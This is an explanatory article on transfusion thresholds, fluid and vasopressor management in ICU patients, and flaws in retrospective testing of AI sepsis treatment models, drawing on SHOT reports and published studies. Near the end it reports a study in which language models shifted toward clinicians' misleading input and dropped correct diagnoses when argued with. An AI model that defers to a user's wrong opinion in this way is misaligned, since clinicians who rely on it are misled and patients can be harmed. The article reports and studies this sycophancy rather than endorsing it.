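Clinicians usually give red cells to a stable, non-bleeding adult when haemoglobin falls below 7 or 8 g/dL (70 or 80 g/L, the unit British laboratories use). Shah, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Association of Anaesthetists guidelines*, cite an analysis of 48 randomised trials with over 20,000 patients, which found this restrictive approach safe and estimated that 41% fewer patients would receive any red cells. The Society of Critical Care Medicine also recommends a restrictive approach in sepsis. Shah and colleagues advise giving one unit at a time, and measuring haemoglobin and examining the patient before and after each unit.

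The main exception is a heart attack, where the guidelines disagree. The UK's transfusion codes set the threshold at 8 g/dL for acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a threatened one). *Expert Panel Recommends Liberal Transfusion Strategy for Hospitalized Patients With AMI* (2025), from the US-based transfusion association AABB, sets it at 10 g/dL. A patient with a haemoglobin of 8.8 g/dL the day after a heart attack would therefore get blood under the AABB threshold but not the UK one.

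AABB's panel estimated 81 deaths per 1,000 patients within 30 days under the higher threshold and 93 under the lower ones. But according to *Current advances in 2025*, a review by an AABB committee, the higher threshold could result in anywhere from 26 fewer deaths per 1,000 to 6 more. Shah and colleagues also count acute brain injury among the unsettled cases. One trial in these patients found better neurological recovery with a threshold of 9 than with 7, while another found no clear difference in its main outcome.

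Someone checking a transfusion recommendation therefore needs to know which rule the software follows and whether the patient meets the exception. The second is often misjudged. Serious Hazards of Transfusion (SHOT) collects reports of transfusion errors and reactions in the UK. In *Transfusion-Associated Circulatory Overload (TACO)*, a chapter of SHOT's annual report, Grey and Firth (2026) reviewed 28 patients whose transfusion carried the code for acute coronary syndrome. Only four had clear evidence of the syndrome, and another four had some evidence. Half of the 28 had no reason for transfusion under any code.

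Most of these patients did have chronic heart disease, which staff had apparently treated as equivalent. The mistake raises both the threshold and the target haemoglobin, so people whose hearts are less able to handle the volume get more blood. A program that takes the code from the record would repeat the mistake.

### Overload, refusal and the wrong patient

In circulatory overload, a transfusion adds more volume than the heart and kidneys can manage, and fluid backs up into the lungs. Grey and Firth counted 214 reports of it in 2025, 18 of them from intensive care or high dependency units. Overload possibly or probably contributed to 24 deaths. Grey and Firth found evidence in 101 of the cases that the transfusion was unnecessary or too large. The risk per transfusion cannot be calculated from these reports alone, and the decisions were made by people, not by AI. The reports can still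 show which facts staff overlook when a measurement seems to justify a transfusion.

SHOT's checklist for overload includes heart failure, valve disease, regular diuretics (drugs that increase urine output), severe anaemia, significant kidney impairment, low albumin, swelling and any intravenous fluid in the past 24 hours. Nearly everyone in intensive care has at least one of these, so the check is useful only if it changes what staff do. In one fatal case, a 64 kg patient with an infected joint had heart failure, a narrowed aortic valve and a haemoglobin of 8.0. Staff completed the checklist and recorded the risks but still gave two units. The haemoglobin rose to 11.7, far above the target of 7 to 9 for acute anaemia. Staff could have withheld the blood, or at least given a single unit and reassessed.

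Some patients refuse blood, and clinicians cannot learn this from laboratory results. SHOT's *Avoidable, Delayed and Under or Overtransfusion (ADU) Case Studies* (2026) describes a Jehovah's Witness in his 80s who had surgery for a broken hip. Afterwards, an on-call team who did not know him gave him blood because his haemoglobin was 7.9, although he was stable and both his advance directive and a plan written the day before ruled out transfusion. In *Avoidable Transfusions*, Booth, Bolton-Maggs and Rosa (2026) count two patients who received blood in 2025 despite withholding consent.

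The patient's identity matters both when staff take the sample and when they hang the bag. In another of SHOT's cases, a nurse swapped the labels on two patients' samples. One patient's haemoglobin seemed to drop from 9.0 to 7.0 g/dL, and staff gave two units. The next day a pharmacist noticed that the chemistry results looked wrong, and the patient's haemoglobin turned out to be 12.9 g/dL. Nothing about a fall of that size would have led software to flag it. In a separate case, staff misread a platelet count of 80 as a haemoglobin of 80 g/L and gave three units to a patient whose haemoglobin later exceeded 20 g/dL.

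Transfusing red cells of the wrong ABO group can kill a patient within hours, because the patient's antibodies destroy the cells. Narayan, Hughes and Poles (2026), in *Headline Data*, found 44 such transfusions in the UK from 2015 to 2025, three of them fatal. In 37 of the 44, staff made the first error when collecting or giving the blood. The last safeguard is to compare the label on the bag with the patient's wristband. Checking earlier whether the patient needs blood does not replace this comparison.

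Compatibility tests also expire. A patient who has had a transfusion or been pregnant in the past three months may have formed new antibodies, so Shah and colleagues limit the sample's validity to three days. During a long ICU stay with repeated transfusions, a sample from the previous week is therefore no longer valid.

### What massive bleeding changes

When a patient is bleeding heavily, waiting for the usual tests can be more dangerous than giving imperfectly matched blood. Most hospitals have a major haemorrhage protocol, which lets staff obtain blood without a haematologist's approval. Group O red cells lack the A and B markers that cause the most dangerous reactions, so staff can give them before the laboratory has identified the patient's blood group.

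| Step | Stable patient | Massive bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to transfuse | Haemoglobin threshold and symptoms | Blood loss and the response of the circulation |
| Red cells | Matched to the patient | Group O at once, then the patient's own group |
| Amount | One unit, then reassess | Repeated units, usually with plasma |
| Haemoglobin | Before and after each unit | Repeated, but staff do not wait for it |
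| Clotting tests | Before treating a suspected clotting problem | Sent early, while treatment continues |
| Identity, sample labels, bedside check, record of each unit | Required | Required |

The requirements in the last row always apply. SHOT (2021) calls for extra care with identification when patients are unconscious or confused, and notes that the law requires a full record of every unit. An unidentified patient gets a wristband with a unique temporary number. A valid refusal of blood still applies, but clinicians will normally treat in an emergency if they have no evidence of the patient's wishes.

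Careless labelling of blood samples can cause delays. SHOT describes a young woman with major trauma whose request form gave a name but whose first sample was labelled "Unknown Unknown". The next samples misspelled "Unknown", and a later one lacked a date of birth. The laboratory could supply blood of her own group only after the seventh sample, so she received scarce group O negative blood for longer.

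The National Comparative Audit of Blood Transfusion's *2025 Audit of Compliance with Major Haemorrhage Protocols* (2026) timed these steps in 3,792 cases, mostly in the UK. The median time from activating the protocol to the first red cells was 20 minutes. The longest step, from collecting the blood to starting the transfusion, took a median of 10 minutes. Patients received blood of their own group after a median of 52 minutes, though Shah and colleagues expect it within 15 to 20 minutes of the laboratory receiving a correctly labelled sample and being told the need is urgent. Standard clotting tests take 27 to 77 minutes on average, so a patient who is bleeding heavily may have lost another litre between the sample and the result.

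### Two misleading haemoglobin results

Suppose a patient's haemoglobin is 8.9 g/dL at two o'clock and 6.8 at three. Software with a threshold of 7 recommends a unit of red cells. But the pulse and blood pressure have not changed, the surgical drains are almost empty, and the nurse took the second sample from an arm with a running drip.

Dilution would easily explain the result. Since 6.8 / 8.9 = 0.76, the sample needs to contain only 24% drip fluid, or about 1 mL in a 4 mL tube. A real fall of that size would take far more. If the patient has 5 litres of blood and fluid replaces each loss as it happens, then:

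blood lost = 5 × ln(8.9 / 6.8) ≈ 1.3 litres

Losing 1.3 litres in an hour would usually affect the pulse or blood pressure, and staff would have had to give a large amount of fluid to replace it. Fluid could also dilute the blood inside the patient without any bleeding, but about 1.5 litres would have to stay in the blood vessels. Most infused salt solution soon leaks into the tissues, so the patient would have needed several litres, which would appear on the fluid chart.

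The other blood results can help reveal contamination. If the drip contains 0.9% saline, the same contamination would make a potassium of 4.0 mmol/L read about 2.8 and a chloride of 105 read about 120. Balanced solutions, which the Society of Critical Care Medicine prefers in sepsis, change these values less because their composition is closer to that of plasma.

Clinicians can settle it by taking a fresh sample from the other arm, or from an arterial line after discarding the fluid in the tubing. A blood gas analyser in the unit can measure haemoglobin within a few minutes, and the laboratory can then confirm it. Waiting does very little harm if this patient is stable. The repeat result may still be slightly below 8.9, because haemoglobin often falls early in septic shock without bleeding. An analysis of one large trial, *Haemoglobin concentration and volume of intravenous fluids in septic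 shock*, attributes most of that fall to something other than the volume of fluid given.

Booth and colleagues report a very similar case. A surgical patient's haemoglobin came back as 6.7, and a consultant told a resident doctor to authorise two units. An hour later a blood gas sample read 9.6, the patient's usual level. The resident filed the result without questioning the plan. A nurse noticed the discrepancy during the second unit, and a repeat test gave 11.0. The first sample had been taken from the arm with the drip.

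Diluted samples accounted for 17 of the 50 UK reports in 2025 of staff transfusing because of an inaccurate result, up from 10 of 49 the year before (SHOT, *Avoidable Transfusions*, 2025). A warning does not always stop staff from preparing blood. SHOT (2019) describes a patient whose haemoglobin was 14.5 before surgery and then read 1.9, probably because the sample came from an arm with a drip. Laboratory staff commented that the results were spurious and needed repeating, yet two units were crossmatched within 15 minutes.

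The same software does not recommend a transfusion for a patient who is bleeding heavily and has a haemoglobin of 9 g/dL. But haemoglobin is measured as a concentration, and bleeding removes red cells and plasma together. A patient with 5 litres of blood at 9 g/dL has 450 g of haemoglobin. After losing 2 litres, the patient has 270 g in the remaining 3 litres, which is still 9 g/dL. The reading drops to 5.4 g/dL only when fluid brings the volume back to 5 litres.

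Haemoglobin can be slow to fall after bleeding. In *Hemorrhagic Shock*, Treml, Kleinsasser and colleagues (2023) removed 65% of the blood from six anaesthetised pigs over 20 minutes and gave no fluid. An hour later, the pigs' haemoglobin still did not differ from that of six pigs that had not bled. Their lactate and glucose, however, had risen immediately. Cells produce lactate when short of oxygen and also in response to adrenaline. ICU patients usually receive fluid, so their haemoglobin should fall sooner.

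A low early haemoglobin reading is therefore worth taking seriously. *How useful are hemoglobin concentration and its variations to predict significant hemorrhage*, a study of 6,402 French trauma patients, found that haemoglobin on arrival at hospital identified major bleeding better than the shock index, which is the heart rate divided by the systolic (upper) blood pressure. *The European guideline on management of major bleeding and coagulopathy following trauma* recommends repeated measurements, because the first result may be normal in early bleeding.

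Vital signs can also mislead. A beta-blocker can keep the pulse low, and a vasopressor can keep the blood pressure up. SHOT's *Cases from ADU Delayed 2016 2022* (2023) includes a bleeding man with a blood pressure of 90/50 and a pulse of 90, whom the on-call doctor described as stable. Shah and colleagues give a systolic pressure below 90 or a pulse above 110 as examples of signs of major haemorrhage, and he met neither. But his shock index (pulse divided by systolic pressure) was 1.0, when about 0.5 to 0.7 is normal. The nurses had seen him deteriorate and tried to get the medical team to act. Staff activated the haemorrhage protocol only after a four-day holiday weekend, and he died the next day.

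Delays like this are at least as serious as unnecessary transfusions. *Delayed Transfusions* (McCullagh, Bolton-Maggs and Rosa, 2026) reports 308 delays in 2025, with 15 associated deaths. Staff had been slow to recognise bleeding in six of the 15. A clinician who waits for another test after every surprising haemoglobin result will spare the first patient an unnecessary unit but may harm the second.

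### Whether to give more fluid

The Society of Critical Care Medicine suggests giving at least 30 mL/kg of salt solution in the first three hours when sepsis has reduced blood flow to the organs. For an 80 kg man, that is 2,400 mL. The evidence is low-certainty, and the society tells clinicians to consider the individual patient when choosing the volume. If an alert or program shows only the recommended volume, whoever reads it still has to consider whether it suits the patient.

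The first thing to check is which weight the software used. For patients with a body mass index above 30, the society allows ideal or adjusted weight in place of actual weight. A man who is 175 cm tall and weighs 130 kg would get 3,900 mL by actual weight but about 2,100 mL by ideal weight. The second thing to check is how much fluid he has already had. If ambulance and emergency staff gave him 1,500 mL and the software reads only the ICU chart, it will leave that fluid out of its total.

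Kidney failure, heart failure and valve disease all make excess fluid harder to tolerate. A patient whose kidneys make no urine retains the excess until dialysis removes it. In heart failure, extra fluid raises the pressure in the lungs without much increase in the amount of blood the heart pumps. A narrowed aortic valve often leaves the heart muscle thick and stiff, so even a small excess can push fluid into the lungs. Too little fluid is also dangerous for these patients, because the heart fills poorly and blood pressure can drop sharply.

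None of these conditions rules out fluid. A dialysis patient flagged for sepsis may be short of fluid after vomiting or a long dialysis session. Clinicians usually compromise by giving a small amount, perhaps 250 mL, and then reassessing the patient. If patients still have poor blood flow after 30 mL/kg, the society accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach, depending on factors such as heart failure and whether a monitored bed is available.

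Clinicians can also test whether the heart will respond to more fluid. In a passive leg raise, staff tilt the bed so that the patient's legs go up and the trunk goes flat, which moves blood from the legs towards the heart. If the heart then pumps noticeably more with each beat, the patient is likely to respond to an infusion. Any effect appears within about a minute, and lowering the legs reverses it. The test adds no fluid to a patient who may already have too much.

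For a patient on a ventilator, another test uses the arterial pressure trace. Pulse pressure is the gap between the upper and lower blood pressure, and in a patient short of fluid it varies more with each machine breath:

pulse pressure variation = (largest − smallest) / average of the two

If pulse pressure swings between 50 and 40 mmHg, the variation is 10 / 45, or 22%. Values above roughly 12% suggest that fluid will help. The test is unreliable if the heartbeat is irregular, the patient is making breathing efforts or the ventilator delivers small breaths. Small breaths are common because the society recommends them for patients with severely inflamed lungs.

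The society prefers such tests to examination alone, again on low-certainty evidence. A positive result shows that the heart can pump more, as it can in most healthy people, but not that the patient needs it to. To judge need, clinicians look for signs of poor blood flow. They measure capillary refill time by pressing on a fingertip until it turns pale, letting go, and counting the seconds until the colour returns. More than about three seconds is usually abnormal. They also follow lactate over several hours, but the society advises against continuing to give fluid just to bring lactate back to normal. An adrenaline infusion can raise lactate by itself, so giving fluid to lower it could fill the patient's lungs with fluid that the circulation did not need.

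### Vasopressors and the blood pressure reading

Clinicians adjust vasopressors to the mean arterial pressure, which is roughly the lower blood pressure reading plus a third of the gap between the lower and upper readings. The Society of Critical Care Medicine recommends an initial target of 65 mmHg in septic shock, and suggests 60 to 65 for people aged 65 or over. The bleeding man with a pressure of 90/50 had a mean of about 63. A program using only his blood pressure and the sepsis target would have detected little wrong, because his mean was close to the target.

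An arterial line measures pressure continuously through a catheter in an artery, connected by fluid-filled tubing to a sensor. The sensor must be level with the heart. If it is 20 cm too low, the weight of the fluid adds about 15 mmHg, so a dangerous mean pressure of 55 mmHg appears as 70. If it is too high, the reading is too low and the patient may get a vasopressor unnecessarily. A bubble, clot or kink can flatten the trace, which lowers the upper pressure and raises the lower one but often leaves the mean more accurate than either.

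When an arterial line shows a mean pressure of 48 and an arm cuff shows 72, the nurse can check the sensor's height, look at the trace, flush the line and repeat the cuff reading within a minute or two. If the patient is alert, has warm hands and is passing urine, the line is probably wrong. But the cuff can also be inaccurate when the pressure is very low, the heartbeat is irregular or the cuff is the wrong size. The society considers either method acceptable in septic shock, but advises an arterial line when cuff readings are inconsistent or the patient needs rising or substantial doses of vasopressor. For the sickest patients, then, a disagreement between the two is a reason to repair or replace the line.

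If the pressure really is low, clinicians next need to find the cause. Sepsis widens the blood vessels, and noradrenaline, the society's first choice, counteracts this directly. But the pressure also falls with bleeding, a failing heart, a large clot in the lung, air trapped around a lung, too much sedation or a severe allergic reaction. In all of these, noradrenaline may raise the pressure while the underlying problem gets worse. Sometimes the pressure falls because the noradrenaline syringe has run out or its line has come loose. Increasing the pump rate does nothing while the line is disconnected, and reconnecting it at the higher rate can send the pressure far too high.

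Pressure can also reach the target while blood flow remains poor. Mottled skin, slow capillary refill, confusion and falling urine output at a mean pressure of 70 suggest that narrowed vessels are keeping the pressure up while too little blood reaches the tissues. More vasopressor could make this worse. An ultrasound scan of the heart may show weak pumping. For patients with septic shock and a weak heart whose fluid and pressure are adequate, the society suggests either adding dobutamine, which strengthens the heartbeat, to noradrenaline or using adrenaline alone.

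Treatment sometimes comes before these checks. If the patient is grey, mottled and barely conscious with very low blood pressure, the society allows clinicians to give fluid and a vasopressor together from the start. It also suggests starting the vasopressor through a vein in the arm rather than waiting for a central line. In that situation, a clinician can accept a recommendation to start noradrenaline and look for the cause while the drug takes effect.

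### Resolving a conflict

When signs disagree in a stable patient, clinicians can start by repeating the measurement, preferably in a different way, because the same method may reproduce the same fault. SHOT describes a patient with leukaemia whose platelets clumped in the sample tube, so the analyser counted too few. The machine flagged possible clumps, but staff gave platelets before anyone looked at the sample under a microscope the next day. Another sample also gave a low count, and the patient received a second unnecessary transfusion. Clinicians can avoid this problem by checking a doubtful arterial line against a cuff reading, or a doubtful haemoglobin against a sample from the other arm.

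The examination takes a minute or two and can begin while the repeat test is running. The clinician looks at the drains, dressings and abdomen, feels the hands, checks capillary refill and asks the nurse what has changed. For an unstable patient, the examination comes first, and treatment should not wait for a repeat result. The clinician then checks the trend. A sudden jump in one value while the others stay level suggests a measurement fault, whereas a slow rise in pulse, lactate and noradrenaline dose suggests a real problem, even if each value still looks acceptable.

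Finally, the clinician asks which cause would explain all the signs. Bleeding would explain a fast pulse, cold hands, rising lactate and a haemoglobin of 9, while a diluted sample would explain a haemoglobin of 6.8 in an otherwise unchanged patient. This reasoning can fail when two things are wrong at once. SHOT reports an elderly man with sepsis whose blood pressure fell and whose haemoglobin measured 5.8, possibly because the sample was diluted. Bleeding would have explained both, and staff activated the major haemorrhage protocol. A repeat test gave 7.3, but because of the first result they still gave him two units of emergency group O negative blood, even though crossmatched blood was available.

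## Retrospective tests: where AI advice goes wrong

Guidelines for septic shock largely leave clinicians to decide how much fluid to give after the first few litres and when to add a second vasopressor. Researchers have built software that learns to answer these questions from past patients' records, and they usually test it on records too. In a retrospective test, researchers run the software on data from patients whose treatment is over, then compare its advice with what clinicians did and how the patients fared. This puts nobody at risk and covers thousands of cases, but it can't show how the same patient would have fared under a different treatment.

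### How a sepsis treatment model is built

Developers first divide each patient's stay into time blocks, most often of four hours. For each block, they record the patient's state as a row of numbers, such as age, blood pressure, lactate and current drug doses. They also define the actions the model can recommend. The model that Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* has twelve possible actions, each combining one of four fluid options (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic) with one of three vasopressor options (none, one or several).

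A reward then scores the results. Sivaraman and colleagues give 15 points if the patient survives to discharge and subtract 15 if the patient dies. Smaller rewards are based on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which runs from 0 to 24, with higher scores meaning worse organ function. Each point of improvement between blocks adds 0.125, each point of worsening subtracts 0.125, and an unchanged score above zero subtracts 0.025. Reinforcement learning looks for the action in each state that leads to the highest total reward over the rest of the stay, with later rewards counting for less.

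Sivaraman and colleagues use a simpler model but score it in the same way. It finds the 100 most similar cases in its training data, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. A treatment that only a few of these patients received can have the lowest rate by chance. Suppose 60 of the 100 received one treatment and nine of them died (15%), while five received another and none died. The model would recommend the second treatment, even though five patients with a true 15% risk of death would all survive 44% of the time (0.85⁵ = 0.44). Software can guard against this by requiring a minimum number of patients per treatment.

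To score the advice, researchers look for patients whose clinicians happened to do what the model recommends. Weighted importance sampling gives these patients more influence:

weight = product, over the blocks so far, of (model's probability of the treatment given / clinicians' probability of it)

value = sum of (weight × later rewards) / sum of weights

The model recommends one treatment, so researchers assign it a high probability, say 0.9, and split the remaining 0.1 among the other eleven treatments, about 0.009 each. Suppose that in each block, clinicians had a 0.5 probability of giving the treatment the patient received. If the treatment matched the advice in all three blocks, the patient's weight is (0.9 / 0.5)³, or 5.8. If the third block didn't match, the weight is 99 times smaller, about 0.06. Stays in these data averaged 30 blocks, so a few patients can dominate the result, and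 Sivaraman and colleagues capped the largest weights to limit this.

The clinicians' probabilities are also estimates, which a second program makes from the recorded data. If a physician withheld fluid because the patient's lungs sounded wet, but nobody charted that finding, the program cannot account for that reason.

Time blocks can also make cause and effect look reversed. Developers often pair the treatment in one block with measurements from the block before, so that the model doesn't learn from measurements taken after the treatment. Suppose a block runs from noon to 16:00, a patient's blood pressure drops at 12:40, and the nurse increases noradrenaline at 12:45. The increase is then paired with the normal pressure from before noon, and the drop looks like a result of the drug.

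In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) examined pairs of events in which ICU staff changed an insulin infusion after a glucose reading, and found this reversal in more than 70% of them. They then trained models on simulated diabetes patients. Models trained on four-hour blocks controlled glucose worse than the simulated clinician they had learned from. Yet retrospective scoring of models trained on blocked data predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the models achieved. Frost and colleagues used a different scoring method from Sivaraman and colleagues, and sepsis may behave differently from diabetes. For sepsis, *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) found that one- and two-hour blocks gave the best and most stable results overall.

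### The AI Clinician and the vasopressin study

The best-known early model is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) write in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that it uses 48 features of the patient's record to recommend fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours, without aiming for any particular blood pressure. They thought this could help, because busy clinicians sometimes leave a treatment unchanged after the patient's condition has changed.

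They also expected errors that someone at the bedside could catch. Some fluid losses are never recorded, so the software might advise more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded with it. It might treat a blood result as accurate when a clinician would suspect a bad sample. Because it uses only the patient's current state, it might also recommend a sudden change in vasopressor dose that clinicians would normally make gradually.

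Jeter and colleagues asked in the title of a 2019 paper whether the AI Clinician had learned optimal treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues cite that paper when discussing unsafe recommendations in unusual cases. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found a bias against aggressive treatment. Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often, so the treatment itself can look harmful. Withdrawing treatment can likewise look safe, because clinicians reduce vasopressors in patients who are recovering. Sivaraman and colleagues compared patients with similar SOFA scores, which should reduce this bias but may not remove it.

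In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower decision: when patients on noradrenaline should also receive vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels. They trained a model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, using hourly blocks of data and 14 measurements that changed over time, and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. Clinicians had started vasopressin in 31% of the test patients, while the model recommended it for 87%. The model also recommended starting it at a lower noradrenaline dose (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, against 0.37 for clinicians). When treatment matched the model's advice, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

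That result depends on how the model was built. It was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour blocks or gave every part of the reward equal weight. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that the reward subtracted 20 points for a death and added one for a reduction in noradrenaline, so many small gains could outweigh a death.

The discount factor, which sets how much rewards shrink with each block, makes this more likely. At 0.99 an hour, a death five days away counts for 30% of its full value (0.99¹²⁰ = 0.30), or about six points, so six early reductions in noradrenaline could cancel it. At 0.95 an hour, the same death counts for only 0.2%. Murray and colleagues write that all the factors they tested, from 0.90 to 0.99, strongly favour long-term outcomes, but this is hard to accept for the lower factors when blocks last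 an hour. At 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11.

The model also had no information on the source of infection, or on when a surgeon drained it. If attentive teams treat the source promptly and also start vasopressin early, their patients may survive because of the prompt treatment rather than the vasopressin. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured factor of moderate strength could explain the whole association. Murray and colleagues add that randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs show a smaller and uncertain effect on deaths (relative risk 0.95, interval 0.87 to 1.04).

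Clinicians have read the study cautiously. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah says the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, attributes survival more to how ill patients are when they start the drug than to the exact timing. A randomised trial can separate the effect of timing from that of illness severity. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* compares starting vasopressin at a noradrenaline-equivalent dose of 0.1 with waiting until 0.4. The trial tests earlier treatment but not the model's choice of patients.

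Few models of this kind have been tested in their own trials. Sivaraman and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues' July 2026 scoping review of reinforcement learning for sepsis among work that judges recommendations in aggregate and without involving clinicians. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of reinforcement learning across health care, of which 45 relied only on historical data, two used a simulator, and three tested their models prospectively in people.

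### Better on average, worse in complex cases

Sivaraman and colleagues examined whether a model that scores well on average can still give poor advice for some patients. They trained their model on 21,065 patients with probable sepsis from MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital, and tested it on 6,928 others. Overall, its recommendations scored 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' recorded decisions. It agreed with the clinicians on fluid in 67.6% of blocks and on vasopressors in 90.5%.

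Survival and death are 30 points apart on this scale and the SOFA rewards are small, so a gain of 2.97, taken literally, would mean about ten fewer deaths per 100 patients. That would be a remarkable effect for adjusting fluids and vasopressors, which is a reason to use the score to compare policies rather than to forecast lives saved.

The researchers then defined complexity in four ways. For each, they counted a patient as complex if the definition applied in at least a fifth of the blocks.

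| Patients | Number | Model minus clinicians (95% interval) | Difference from other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,928 | +2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) | |
| Abnormal values in at least five of eight systems | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00, significant |
| Plausible treatments far apart on the grid | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83, significant |
| Four or more plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78, not significant |
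| SOFA score of 10 or higher | 1,819 | +2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14, not significant |

The intervals for all three negative estimates include zero, so the model may have done no worse than clinicians in those groups. But its advantage clearly shrank for patients with many abnormal systems and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. Severe illness alone did not reduce the advantage. The model may do better with a patient who has severe but straightforward septic shock than with one who is less ill but has heart failure, poor liver function and conflicting blood results.

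The model predicted death about as well for patients with many plausible treatments as it did overall (0.746 and 0.742, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), yet its treatment advice for that group had a negative estimated value. Among patients with high SOFA scores, prediction fell to 0.679 while the value of the advice held up. A vendor's figure for predictive accuracy therefore gives clinicians little help in deciding how carefully to check a treatment recommendation.

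A clinician can count abnormal systems from the chart in less than a minute. The number and spread of plausible treatments come from the model, so staff would see them only if the software displayed them. The model was trained and tested on one hospital's patients, so how it would perform elsewhere is unknown.

### Missing, old and estimated values

Many of the facts that make a case complex are missing from the data or recorded in a misleading form. Clinicians order lactate when they are worried, so a missing value may mean that the patient looked well or that the team was busy. Data on care before admission can be missing too. Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) note in *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* that pivotal moments in sepsis care happen in the emergency department. Two of the three outside datasets in the vasopressin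 study covered only intensive care.

Other values are old because Kalimouttou and colleagues filled each gap by carrying the last measurement forward, which they describe as reflecting clinical practice. A clinician also relies on the last lactate, but usually knows roughly when it was taken. Shorter time blocks make the timing of treatments more precise but create more gaps. If lactate is measured every six hours and each block lasts one hour, five of every six lactate values are copies.

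A third group of values is imputed, or estimated by software. Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022), in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, filled gaps using values from similar patients. Such an estimate may be reasonable for the group but wrong for an individual, especially an unusual one. The claim of superhuman performance rests on retrospective data, so some of the model's success was on patients whose measurements were estimated.

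Some facts appear only in notes. When Sivaraman and colleagues turned six records into written cases for physicians, they added examination findings and scans from the discharge notes. The model had used only structured data, such as charted observations, medications and past diagnoses. A clinician at the bedside would also have access to information the model lacked, but would need time to read the notes and examine the patient.

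A single old lactate measurement can change a recommendation. Suppose a patient is on noradrenaline and a vasopressin model carries old values forward. At this noradrenaline dose, the model recommends vasopressin when lactate is above 2.5 mmol/L. Real models combine many measurements, although lactate was among the four that most influenced the model in the vasopressin study.

| Time | Lactate in the patient | Lactate used by the model | Recommendation |
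|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | 4.4, measured | 4.4 | Add vasopressin |
| 09:00 | About 3.0, no sample | 4.4 | Add vasopressin |
| 12:00 | About 1.8, no sample | 4.4 | Add vasopressin |

At 06:00 the team waits to see whether fluid and antibiotics work. By noon the treatment has worked, and the AI would withdraw its recommendation if given a new sample. Without that sample, the patient may receive a drug that can reduce blood flow to the gut and fingers. The reverse error is more dangerous. If lactate was 1.6 at 06:00 and has since risen to 5, the AI still recommends no change while the patient deteriorates.

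Carrying values forward also affects what the model learns. If a similar patient in the training data started vasopressin at 11:00 and had the next lactate measurement at 12:00, the whole six-hour improvement appears in the hour after the drug. Lactate was part of the reward in the vasopressin study, so a model trained this way can attribute improvement from the earlier treatment to vasopressin.

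To notice the old value, a clinician would need to see "lactate 4.4, measured 06:00, six hours old" beside the recommendation. An imputed value would need to be labelled as not measured. It would also help to show that the advice changes if lactate is below 2.5, so that the clinician knows which test is worth repeating. The recommendation panel in Sivaraman and colleagues' study showed a plan, a label of low mortality risk and a sentence explaining that the advice came from 100 similar patients, but nothing that would reveal that a lactate value was six hours old.

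### When a clinician's opinion steers a language model

Language models can read notes, but their answers also depend on what the clinician types. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. Each model first received the case alone, then with either an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps or a misleading list that left out the correct diagnosis and included potentially harmful steps. With either list, the model still had instructions to do its own analysis.

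The models' answers shifted towards whichever opinion they were given. With expert input, the share of answers with at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%, and the correct diagnosis appeared on the model's list more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of the gain in diagnosis came from copying, because the expert's list contained the correct one. Misleading input made the correct diagnosis appear less often, by 5.4 points on average, but by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and by almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro.

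Clinicians had graded each harmful step by the worst harm it could do. On average across the models, 41.0% of the steps that could cause severe harm and 32.1% of those that could cause death appeared in at least one of 20 repeated runs. Only 5.3% of the potentially fatal steps appeared in more than half the runs, so a clinician who asks once will sometimes be given such a step but often will not.

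Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o always gave up a wrong diagnosis when given a good argument for the right one, but it also gave up a right diagnosis 97% of the time when given a plausible argument for a wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on resisted both kinds of argument, accepting only about 27% of valid corrections. The meaning of a model's agreement therefore depends on the model, and clinicians can rarely tell which kind they are using.

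These were mostly diagnostic puzzles, with no drug infusions to adjust. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the rates may not apply to the models clinicians use now. The order of the conversation still matters, because a model can't copy an opinion it hasn't been given. For models that tend to agree with the user, Lopez and colleagues advise asking for the model's answer before giving one's own.

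### Why agreement is weak confirmation

Even when the clinician asks first, the clinician and the model may both be relying on the same incomplete chart. Suppose there are two possible treatments, and each chooses the right one 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68).

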